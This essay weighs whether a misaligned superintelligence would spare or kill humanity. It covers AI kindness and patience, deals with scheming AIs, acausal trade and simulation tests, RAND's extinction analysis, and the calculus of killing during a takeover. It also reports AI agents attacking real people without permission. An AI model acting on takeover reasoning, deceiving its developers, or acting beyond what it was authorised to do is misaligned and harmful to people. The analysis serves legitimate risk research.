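A superintelligence could examine and revise its own desires. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks that concern for existing weak beings would not survive this. He compares it to the concern people once had for the gods in the sky. Their descendants lost that concern without deciding to be cruel, because in their new understanding of the world it no longer applied to anything. An AI might similarly conclude that "existing", "weak" and "preference" are confused ideas. If it still wanted to be kind, it might see no reason to favour people who are already alive over the better beings it could create.

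Christiano replies that this claim would apply to humans too, since they would face the same reflections. He doesn't believe that humanity would discard 99% of its kindness if it had long enough to think. Another commenter argues that an AI with some kindness would foresee the danger and steer its own development away from horrifying results. Habryka responds that the process need not feel horrifying to the AI. He gives the example of people who reason their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. They are content with their conclusion, but he finds the reasoning that led them to it horrifying.

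Both predictions go far beyond any evidence. Habryka's argument shows that an AI's kindness at the moment of takeover might not protect people for long, but not that the kindness would disappear before it had done any good. An AI that had already put people somewhere safe could keep them there with very few resources, and would need a reason to stop.

If traces of human preferences survive in an AI, they might not all be nice. A commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power over others, or of an enemy's suffering. The commenter might prefer extinction to the result. Christiano agreed that an AI could easily have wishes about humans that conflict with our own. He disputed only that it would be indifferent. His argument is therefore a reason to think death by indifference is less likely, but it doesn't show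 that what happens instead would be good.

### When slight care would not be enough

Even if a misaligned AI cared about humans slightly and in the right way, people might still die because the AI was unwilling to wait, was racing a rival, or would always choose one more galaxy over sparing them.

An AI that values the future less than the present would lose far more by pausing to protect people than a perfectly patient AI would. A perfectly patient AI that paused for a month would lose only about one part in 66 billion of the universe it could reach. If an AI instead discounted the future by 1% a year, so that anything that happened a year later was worth 1% less to it, it would lose 0.08% of everything it values, or one part in 1,200, by delaying all its plans for a month. Even an hour's delay would lose it about a millionth. To lose less than a millionth from a month's delay, an AI would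 have to give events 58,000 years from now at least half the weight it gives to events today.

Slight care would not save people from an AI that was nearly as impatient as humans are. Greenblatt counts even a willingness to give up one part in a thousand as a large motivation. He replies that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and would be readier to accept deals from humans. Grace adds that people seldom have goals a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build AI that does. This is persuasive for very impatient AIs. But an AI that discounts at 1% a year would lose only about 5% by waiting five years for a takeover, so it could be willing to wait for power and still be too impatient to spare anyone.

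The delay might be shorter than a month. Greenblatt suggests that the AI could build at full speed until it could make shelters, pause only while it moved people into them, and then carry on. Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of very fast progress implies a delay of hours or days. If a year's delay lost the AI 1% of what it values, a day's delay would still lose it about 27 millionths.

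Competition alone would not necessarily eliminate an AI's slight kindness toward people. If one line of AIs devoted a millionth of its output to people in every generation and its rivals devoted none, it would take almost 700,000 generations to fall to half its rivals' size. The danger is greatest in a short and decisive race, where a month's pause could let a rival win. An AI could postpone most of its minor wishes until after it had won, but it would have to keep people alive during the race. The best it could do might be to scan their brains quickly and revive them later, if it had time even for that.

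Suppose that an AI can reach a billion galaxies, and that sparing humanity means giving up one of them. Whether the AI would do so depends on how much it values the last galaxy. One galaxy is a billionth of the total, which sounds like little enough for even a slightly kind AI to give up, but it contains something like a hundred billion stars. An AI whose returns do not diminish would value the last galaxy as much as the first.

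Let *N* be the number of galaxies a misaligned AI can reach and *k* the value it puts on keeping people alive. If the AI has linear returns, every galaxy is worth as much to it as the first. If it has diminishing returns, each galaxy is worth less than the one before. A logarithm is a standard way to represent diminishing returns.

| Returns | Value if it kills people | Value if it spares them | It spares them if |
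|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | N | (N − 1) + k | k is greater than 1 |
| Diminishing | ln N | ln(N − 1) + k | k is greater than about 1/N |

In the linear case, the AI spares people only if they are worth more to it than a galaxy of whatever else it wants, regardless of *N*, the number of galaxies it already has. In the diminishing case, it spares them if *k* is more than a billionth, where *k* = 1 would mean it values people as much as multiplying its galaxies by 2.7. This threshold falls as *N* grows, because losing one galaxy matters less to an AI that has more of them.

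An AI could prefer that people live and still kill them, because it preferred something else more and never had enough of it. This is a serious problem for the argument that an AI would spare humans if it cared about them slightly. A reader of the Redwood Research notes suspects that most AIs would choose a world with humans over an otherwise identical world without them, because humans feature so heavily in their training. But that does not mean they would choose humans over an extra solar system's worth of computers.

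Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of slight care, in which the AI would give up a small share of its resources for humans, not merely choose them when nothing else was at stake. He doubts, for example, that humans who met aliens that wanted to keep their planet would kill them to turn it into computers, however useful the computers might be. People who held back would do so out of respect for those already living there, without first comparing the planet with every other use for its matter.

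An AI could also give people a share of its resources if each of its drives controlled part of the budget. A drive with a billionth of the influence might then get a billionth of the resources, even if every drive had linear returns. Christiano similarly describes a mind as an economy of smaller agents. But an AI that thought hard about its goals might settle on one and drop the rest. Another reader of the Redwood notes gave that about a 50% chance. So even if we knew that an AI gave humans "a millionth of its concern", we couldn't infer what share of its resources it would spend on them without knowing how its mind turns preferences into decisions.

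### Evidence and intuition

Some premises in this dispute are empirical. Researchers can measure how much people spend on animals, and how much of that money goes on what the animals themselves seem to want. AI companies know which tasks they train on and could check whether that training penalises kindness. Experimenters can test whether present models value people for their own sake, whether they discount the future, and whether they keep trading small favours for larger gains as the sums grow. Such tests provide less evidence about a superintelligence that has rewritten itself, but they could strengthen or weaken Christiano's starting point.

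Other premises rest on intuitions about possible minds. Nobody can count the forms that pseudokindness could take, so the "narrow target" claim is a matter of judgement. Christiano's assumption that an AI's drives would be numerous and fairly independent also rests on intuition, as does Habryka's prediction about what would survive reflection. Whether a superintelligence would have linear or diminishing returns to resources is just as uncertain and may matter most, because with linear returns even sincere and well-aimed kindness might not be enough.

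These uncertainties are reasons not to be nearly certain either way. The human example and the way developers train AI make it hard to justify a near-zero probability that a misaligned AI would care slightly about humans. But survival also requires that the care be of the right kind, that it last, and that the AI be patient enough to act on it. If each of these four conditions, including the slight care itself, had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be about 41%.

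## Whether trade or outside pressure could keep humans alive

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it gained something by doing so. People might offer it useful work, or have an agreement with it that it had reason to honour. Someone beyond Earth might also offer it something in return for keeping people safe.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The most familiar hope that trade could keep humans alive rests on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In the essay on sunlight published by MIRI, Yudkowsky works through an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

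| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Each country ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hotdogs it wanted, and works less than it would without trade. In the time each country needs to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Both countries gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, and here they trade at two.

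Now suppose that Freedonia could take Sylvania's land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if the land would save it two, Freedonia does better by taking the land. This is consistent with Ricardo's law, which compares trading with not trading and assumes that both parties continue to exist and keep what they own. Yudkowsky points out that the law did not save horses from the glue factory once people had cars. It also did not make peaceful trade the most profitable policy for Europeans in America, because the work of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

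Comparative advantage is a reason to expect people's work to have some value to an AI. But for trade alone to keep people alive, their work has to be worth more to the AI than what it could make with the land, energy and materials they need to live. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people on Earth could turn its sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could. He compares buying sunlight with human goods to getting $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault might like the cookie, but he can buy one for less elsewhere.

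### A ruler's interest in its subjects

Economists have long studied rulers who could rob their subjects but often chose to tax them instead. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies that work to an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step.

At first, humans can still punish the AI, for example by cutting off its electricity. If they would lose less by punishing a theft than they would from the theft, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc it wants instead of stealing it. If they would lose more, the AI steals and goes unpunished, as some human criminals do because perfect policing would be too expensive.

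Next, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other areas. If it takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. So the AI might prefer to "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Let *S* be what it gets in a year when it takes everything, *T* what it gets each year by skimming, and *s* what it gets each year after people have left. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. It skims if:

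T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI leaves people enough as long as it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

In the third step the AI has no rivals and people have nowhere to go. The same condition applies, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything produce little. The AI taxes people and gives them nothing in return, but it leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in the country's prosperity. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that raised their output.

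The last case is an AI with no long-term stake in humanity and one chance to take what it can. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if E, the value of the zinc it would buy, discounted for the wait, is at least I, the value of what it could get by ignoring people. If the AI gives the later period a weight of β, the condition is β ≥ I / E. A less patient AI ignores people, and they survive but stay poor.

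Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI has little patience. He expects a digital mind with backups to be very patient. He also warns against the proposal to train AIs to care only about the near future so that they won't seek power, because such an AI would have more reason to plunder if it became powerful anyway.

The conclusion depends on the AI getting less zinc each year after it takes everything than it would by taxing people. Suppose instead that robots could run the mines and produce 50 a year. The AI would then spare people only if δ were at least (100 − 40) / (100 − 50), or 1.2, and no AI that values the future less than the present can meet that condition. Patience would make things worse, because a patient AI would give more weight to the robots' higher output in later years.

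Thompson argues that an AI's computing power would have better uses than mining, such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave dull work to people. That would be true if the AI's capacity were fixed, but an AI that can build more computers and simple robots can run a mine without diverting computing power from engineering. The robots would require energy and materials, some of which people are using.

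The last step has a similar gap. People who make only what they need have no zinc worth stealing, but they still occupy a planet the AI might want. Thompson does consider an AI that wants nothing people make and harms them only as a side effect. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop and would have more reason to find a way to pay as the harm grew, but having more reason to pay would not give them anything the AI wants.

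The model is most convincing for the period when an AI still needs people to run its mines, power stations and chip factories. Under the model, a selfish ruler has good reason not to kill its workers until it can replace them with better ones.

### Deals made before a takeover

People might do better to bargain while they can still switch the AI off. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying schemers, AIs that secretly work against their developers, to reveal their misalignment and help against more dangerous successors. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that it doesn't matter whether an AI has inner experiences as long as it responds to incentives.

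Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* estimates that a misaligned AI might accept a payment of about 10 cents a day if it strongly prefers a small, safe gain to a gamble. Developers could easily afford that, and a long record of paying it could give the AI reason to believe their promises to pay.

Suppose an AI would be 95% as satisfied with a small, secure income as with the whole universe, and would lose everything if it tried to take over and failed. It would accept the income rather than attempt a takeover with a 90% chance of success, but it would attempt one with a 99% chance. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would be much harder to buy off, because even a one-in-a-million chance of ruling the universe would be worth more to it than any ordinary income. A commenter under *Making deals with early schemers* therefore thinks the case for offering deals is strongest if AIs have diminishing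 returns to resources.

Payments like these stop working when the AI becomes confident it can take over. Shlegeris writes in his summary of *Making deals with early schemers* that AIs powerful enough to do so probably won't want the deal.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs legal personhood, with inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computers they need to exist. It argues that a superintelligence would have rational reasons to stay loyal to such a contract. That may be true while humans or rival AIs can still enforce the terms, but no court could enforce them after a takeover.

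Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI that promised to treat people well while it was weak would not keep its word once it was strong. They think humans evolved a sense of honour because a good reputation is useful among people who deal with one another repeatedly, and because a dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than a precise calculation of when cheating pays. They doubt that training would give an AI the same instinct. They also argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises, since nobody could punish it for breaking them.

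They consider a case in which both sides badly need a deal. An AI company knows that a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy humanity and the company's own AI. The company could release its AI first, in exchange for a promise of a good future for humans. Even if the AI could bind itself, the company couldn't tell a binding promise from a lie or an honest mistake.

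Yudkowsky and Soares compare the company to someone buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, paying $8,000 makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. But a clever salesman who sees that the buyer can't judge cars will offer a broken one. Similarly, if a desperate company would release the AI whether or not its promise was good, the AI gains nothing by making a good one.

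Two parties with reason to betray each other can sometimes still cooperate if each can verify what the other will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing, whatever the other does, so the standard analysis has both of them inform, even though both would serve less time if both stayed silent. In 2014 MIRI researchers studied programs that could read each other's code before choosing. One, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is different. Two superintelligences might be able to deal with each other in this way, but humans can't read an AI well enough to know what it will do, let alone what its much smarter successor will do.

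Even a sincere promise from a weak AI might not bind the later, stronger AI. Yudkowsky and Soares note that few adults feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four. They don't think this excuses humans for cheating AIs, and they object to people who promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer and never meant to pay.

AIs also have reason to distrust humans. *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control what an AI sees and remembers, so it can do little to check what they tell it. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* adds that no AI company can be sure it will have the power to pay in the distant future. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon. This avoids much of the problem with promises, but a deal completed before a takeover can't protect anyone afterward.

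Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case against trusting an AI to keep a promise to hand over half the universe. Their case that it would not give up even a small amount is weaker. A slight preference for keeping promises, or slight kindness, could be enough for an AI to spare one planet, and it is hard to be sure that an AI trained on human writing would have neither.

### Aliens who might buy us

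The AI might keep people because someone else wanted them. In the comments on David Matolcsi's post about bargaining with AI, Soares said humans were more likely to survive through the AI selling stored brain scans to nearby aliens than through any bargain with distant humans.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that any aliens spreading through space probably started at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would have reached Earth already. Even if they and the AI expanded towards each other at almost the speed of light, they would not meet for about 50 million years. An AI that expected to wait that long to sell humans would have good reason to keep scans of them, which need only storage, and little reason to keep a living population. Aliens who insisted on an unbroken line of living humans could change that,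 but only if the AI foresaw this demand before it killed anyone.

The buyers might not be kind, either. Soares expects many bidders with many purposes, few of them friendly to humans, and thinks the result would more likely be weird than nice. He first suggested "oblivion" when asked what people should expect after an intelligence explosion.

Some participants in the discussion proposed a form of insurance, in which many species agree that those who build safe AI will give resources to the AIs of those who fail, provided those AIs spare their makers. One commenter guessed that evolved life might control half of all resources, and thought the arrangement could still prevent the worst killing if the true share were one in a thousand. Soares replied that the premiums would be high, because species would tend to fail together. He also thought the distant species might prefer to rescue us by running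 simulations of us themselves instead of giving resources to an AI.

### The AI that might be in a test

Matolcsi's own proposal relies on future humans. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads across space, it could run many simulations of societies on the verge of building AI. These would be realistic enough that a young AI taking over inside one could not tell it from reality.

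To pass the simulators' test, the AI would have to prevent other dangerous AIs, leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and change its own code so that it could never go back on this. It would have to make that change before it became smart enough to find out whether its world was real. An AI that passed would receive ten planets in the real universe, while one that failed would get only a computer to run on.

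An AI that had just taken over our world would have to consider that it might be in such a test. If the world is real, sparing people loses it one planet. If the world is a simulation, sparing people gains it ten. Let *q* be its probability that it is being tested. If it values every planet equally, it should spare people if:

10q > 1 − q

That is true if *q* is greater than one in eleven. The AI could later conquer the galaxy and become certain its world was real, but by then it would have made itself unable to harm the people on Earth.

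Soares had already argued that clever decision theory would not save us. He saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of an Earth-like civilisation are the most obvious candidates to simulate Earth at this moment, and that they would care what happened to its people. He published his post partly so that an AI might read it and take it as evidence that such people exist.

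Soares also thinks a sensible AI would ignore threats, because giving in to them invites more. Matolcsi agrees but says his plan is an offer rather than a threat, since even an AI that fails the test should end up glad to have existed. He would ask the AI for one planet in exchange for ten. The schemes Soares criticizes would ask it for half the universe and give it less in return.

One commenter pointed out that an AI that won could also run simulations, in which young AIs were rewarded for ignoring humans. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the reward. Some humans would give many planets to save one Earth, and an AI that valued all planets equally would not match that offer.

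Soares's sharper criticism was that the simulations add nothing, because an AI that cares about the whole universe should consider how much it gains overall, not how many copies of it somebody runs. Several commenters agreed, and Matolcsi largely accepted the point for AIs that reason this way. He still wants the simulations in case the first AI to take over thinks more like a person and simply asks whether it is probably in a test.

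### Who would pay, and why for us

Removing the simulations leaves *acausal trade*, cooperation between parties that cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. Two FairBots come close to this, since each chooses by working out the other's choice. In this case, the parties are an AI that has defeated humanity and humans who succeeded somewhere else. Those humans might live in another branch of reality, if quantum physics splits the world whenever a chance event could go either way. They use some of their resources to further the AI's goals if they predict that it spares people, and it spares people if it predicts that they will do this.

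The AI would have to be compensated for any delay to its expansion, as well as for the planet. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach, even with aliens competing for the same space. If humans succeed in a share *p* of the relevant branches, and the AI values resources equally in all of them, the humans who succeed would have to give it a share *f* of what they own such that p × f is greater than (1 − p) / 100 million.

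| How often humans succeed | Share of their resources the winners must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 11 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | Practically everything |

Survivors would have enough resources for the bargain unless success is extremely rare, and Soares argued that it might be. A 20% estimate of humanity's chances may only reflect a person's uncertainty, and the outcome could already be settled in nearly every branch that starts from today. If people in a doomed world were 75 coin tosses away from success, about one branch in 38 billion trillion would survive, and the survivors could hardly secure a single star for the rest even if they traded everything they had. He later stressed that he chose 75 to mark that threshold, not as an estimate.

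Matolcsi didn't find such odds believable, because the world is chaotic and an event such as a war over Taiwan that halted chip production could change the outcome. A commenter used Soares's own career as a counterexample. If his work lowers the risk by even one part in 10 billion, and chance decided whether he was born, then a little luck 35 years ago changed humanity's prospects by far more than his figure allows. Soares agreed that luck could easily change the outcome if the branches split 50 years ago. But he thought the winners in those branches would be less attached to us and have many more lost worlds to save.

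What the winners can offer depends on the ratio of lost worlds to successful ones, so the number of lost worlds matters less than it seems. Matolcsi replies similarly to the worry that every AI wants something different. If one AI in a hundred wants paperclips, the winners can use a hundredth of the resources they offer to make paperclips, and each kind of AI still gets its fair return.

Soares also expected other bidders. An AI elsewhere that wanted staples might offer two planets' worth of paperclips for one planet's worth of staples. But our AI would have many planets to sell. Humans would only have to outbid the others for one planet and compensate the AI for the delay, and Matolcsi's tenfold offer leaves some room for that.

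It is harder to settle whether the winners would want to give up the resources. Soares guessed that they would rather spend them on good lives of their own. Anyone who wants the most total happiness would agree, since ten planets could hold more happiness than one. Matolcsi replies that a small minority could provide the resources, and he intends to be part of it. Other commenters doubted that he could commit his future self. They compared him to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and ignores the vow as a rich adult. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well honour the vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same doubt about a grown-up AI, and it is at least as hard to dismiss for humans.

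Matolcsi offered Soares a bet, to be decided by judges. While they were settling the terms, Soares conceded part of the argument. He had claimed that the winners couldn't tell real lost civilisations from the countless ones that never existed, so they would spread their payments too thinly. He now accepted that they could wait until a real species in their own region was about to build a dangerous AI, and deal with that one. He also accepted that a share of aliens "not vanishingly small" might pay out of obligation rather than on a whim. He still thought the scheme amounted to selling humans to local aliens, and was just as strange.

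Matolcsi thinks the argument is a strong reason not to put the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%. He is too confident in a mechanism that nobody can test. The AI must take seriously trading partners it can't see, people who avoid an AI takeover must remember those who don't, and nobody else can make the AI a better offer. He admits that an AI might dismiss the idea, as many shrewd people would. But an AI that gave the scheme even modest credence would have some reason to keep humans alive, so anyone who is nearly certain of extinction has to explain why it would give the scheme almost none.

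How much of humanity the AI preserved would depend on what it was offered for each outcome. Matolcsi would give it ten planets for leaving humanity in peace, with deductions for everyone it killed, but he would still give two for a small free population or for uploads alone. The deductions would do little to restrain an AI that was still fighting for control, because it would give up a few planets to destroy a country if doing so even slightly improved its chance of winning the universe.

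## Whether AI could kill everyone, and when killing would serve it

An AI that wanted everyone dead, or didn't mind if they died, would still have to be capable of killing them all. In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper, by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, considers only whether an AI could wipe out humanity, not whether it would try.

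Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, live in so many places and adapt so well. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or a heated climate, and did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

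| Threat | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | There are too few warheads to reach everyone or ruin all farmland. |
| Engineered disease | Possible, but RAND could not tell whether it was likely | Isolated communities would survive the first outbreak. |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | It would take a huge industrial effort that nobody noticed in time. |

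The nuclear finding holds even if AI gains access to the weapons. According to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, RAND thought strict safeguards now prevent AI from causing a launch, but this could change if governments bring AI into launch decisions. Vermeer writes that even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

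A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. RAND couldn't rule out a deadlier disease, but to kill everyone, an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole Earth too hot to live on. RAND called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its own hypothesis (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). Vermeer says it would be very hard for AI to get rid of us all, which is a fair summary, but RAND could dismiss only one of the three threats.

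RAND concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, could persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and could keep running without humans to maintain it.

### The last few thousand people

If 4,000 people are enough to restart the population, an attack would have to kill all but one person in two million. Each step towards that figure is harder than the last, because the remaining survivors are the hardest to reach.

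As RAND acknowledges, an AI could combine several methods, and then no single one would have to be so lethal. But the methods might all fail in the same places. Two attacks that each killed a random 99.9% of people would leave about 8,300 alive. If both missed the same 0.1%, because those people live on remote islands or in high valleys, 8.3 million would survive. But RAND also cautions that a small, broken population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

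Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster supports only the first part of such an argument. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would also take something that has been very improbable in the past or has never happened. Humanity has never faced a superintelligence, so its long record of surviving plagues and wars is less reassuring than it looks.

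The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND tested the wrong plan, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that took power by killing a similar share of people, about one in 8,000, could kill the rest later by any means and over any period.

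This is a good answer to the assumption that extinction has to come from a single attack, but it doesn't show that the victor would want to kill the survivors. The German occupiers went on to murder most of the country's Jews and left most other Dutch people alive, so who died depended largely on what the occupiers wanted.

Isolation can protect a remote village from a plague, but not from boiling oceans or a blocked Sun. Fast industrial expansion would kill the villagers even if nobody knew they existed. RAND says extinction is implausible unless somebody is seeking it, but it examined only three threats, and industrial expansion was not one of them. The one route that RAND called a true extinction threat would also leave people nowhere to live.

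*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a story of this kind in which nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all paid work and come to outnumber human voters. Solar panels then become a more profitable use of farmland than crops, and most of the remaining humans starve. The paper defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, so not all of its stories end in extinction. In this one, a few people who grew their own food might survive for as long as the robots had no use for their land.

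### Which of RAND's assumptions have aged

Some of RAND's requirements now look easier to meet than others. Computer security, one of the barriers between an AI and the physical systems it would have to control, has weakened the most.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike earlier tests, this one had no planted way in. AISI gave each model only an objective. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and used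 $168 of computing.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was fighting back, and a setup error let the models reach protected systems sooner than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, this requirement is much less remote now than it sounded in May 2025.

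Hacking matters less for extinction than for mass death. An AI that could shut down power grids and hospitals might kill a great many people, but the remote populations that other attacks would miss also depend least on such systems. Breaking into a company also doesn't show that an AI could fire nuclear missiles. The AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf points out in the Scripps News story that nuclear facilities aren't connected to the public internet. Somebody had to carry Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, into the system on a USB drive.

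Some new evidence also concerns deception, but it is harder to interpret. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later investigated why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. So an AI can act against people without being told to. But AISI noticed, and to meet RAND's requirement an AI would have to hide a lethal project for as long as the project took. Nobody has found an AI working towards human extinction.

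Sceptics are most confident about the difficulty of turning a design into a physical weapon. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares it to building with Lego without the instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing. Xing says that if the process were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Xing adds that descriptions of chemical weapons have long been public, yet such weapons are rare because laws and police control the supply chains.

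Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, replies that a much smarter AI might trick a person into doing the physical work. Soares thinks an AI might use an automated laboratory instead. Either method would still involve the trial and error that Xing describes, and nobody knows how much of it a superintelligence could avoid by thinking harder. Xing's second point applies only until an AI takes power. Police and regulators can protect people from an AI that is trying to take power, but not from one that already controls the police and the supply chains.

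RAND's assumption that an AI would need people to keep its machines running has held up best. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues made a stronger version of the argument in the magazine Noema in 2023. They pointed out that people mine the metals, ship the parts, build the power stations and lay the cables on which AI depends. They argued that a superintelligence would see this and try to preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. They also expected robotics to advance far more slowly than software, because robots can't be copied almost instantly as software can.

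That gap remains three years later. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling Tesla's Optimus robots to consumers, and no robots are building more robots in a self-sustaining chain of factories. But the gap could close quickly once capable machines are common. RAND warned in a separate paper on robotics that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

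This dependence protects people only until the AI can replace them, as with Thompson's selfish ruler. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, two AIs win a world war with the help of human allies and keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while quietly building a robot economy that needs no people. They wait until it is ready before breaking down the living world, including humans, for materials and fuel.

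RAND's critics also object that a superintelligence would not limit itself to three threats that humans already know about. Soares says he is worried about an AI that "does not need to take our nukes" because it can develop something better from almost nothing. Xing calls this kind of appeal to an unfathomable mind "handwaving", and nobody can test a claim about a weapon they can't describe. But the objection can only add ways to kill people, and RAND already found one that would leave no refuge. An AI that had all power and no need of workers could therefore almost certainly kill everyone if it chose to. RAND's reasons for doubt remain strong for an AI that is still fighting to gain power.

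### When killing helps an AI win

A weaker AI may have more reason to kill than a stronger one. An AI only slightly stronger than its opponents might lose if it leaves them alive, while one too strong for anyone to resist gains almost nothing by killing them.

Let *p* be an AI's chance of taking over if it avoids killing people, and *q* its chance if it kills a large part of humanity. Let *w* be the value it places on those people's lives, as a share of the value it places on winning. It kills them if:

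q − p > w

Suppose that *w* is one in a million, which is easily enough to make a patient AI spare people after it has won. The AI would also spare them if it were already 99.99999% sure of winning, because killing them could raise its chances by at most one in 10 million. But if killing them would raise its chances from 60% to 70%, it would gain 100,000 times more than it lost, so it would kill them. It would spare them in that case only if it cared about people at least a tenth as much as about winning. Greenblatt likewise says in his notes for Redwood Research that tiny motives to keep people alive could prevent many deaths from industrial expansion but few from the takeover itself.

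Killing people could also make an AI less likely to succeed. Greenblatt notes that an AI might spare people to keep human allies during a transition. A weak AI would also need people to run its power stations. In these cases, even an AI that cared nothing for people would have a practical reason to limit the killing, and it might kill soldiers and officials while protecting engineers.

Christiano suggests in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* that weak AIs might threaten humans to make them back down, and carry out some of those threats. A threat to destroy cities works only while there are people left to give in. The worst case is probably that a government doesn't believe a threat or can't comply in time, and the AI carries it out. That could kill millions or billions of people, but nowhere near everyone.

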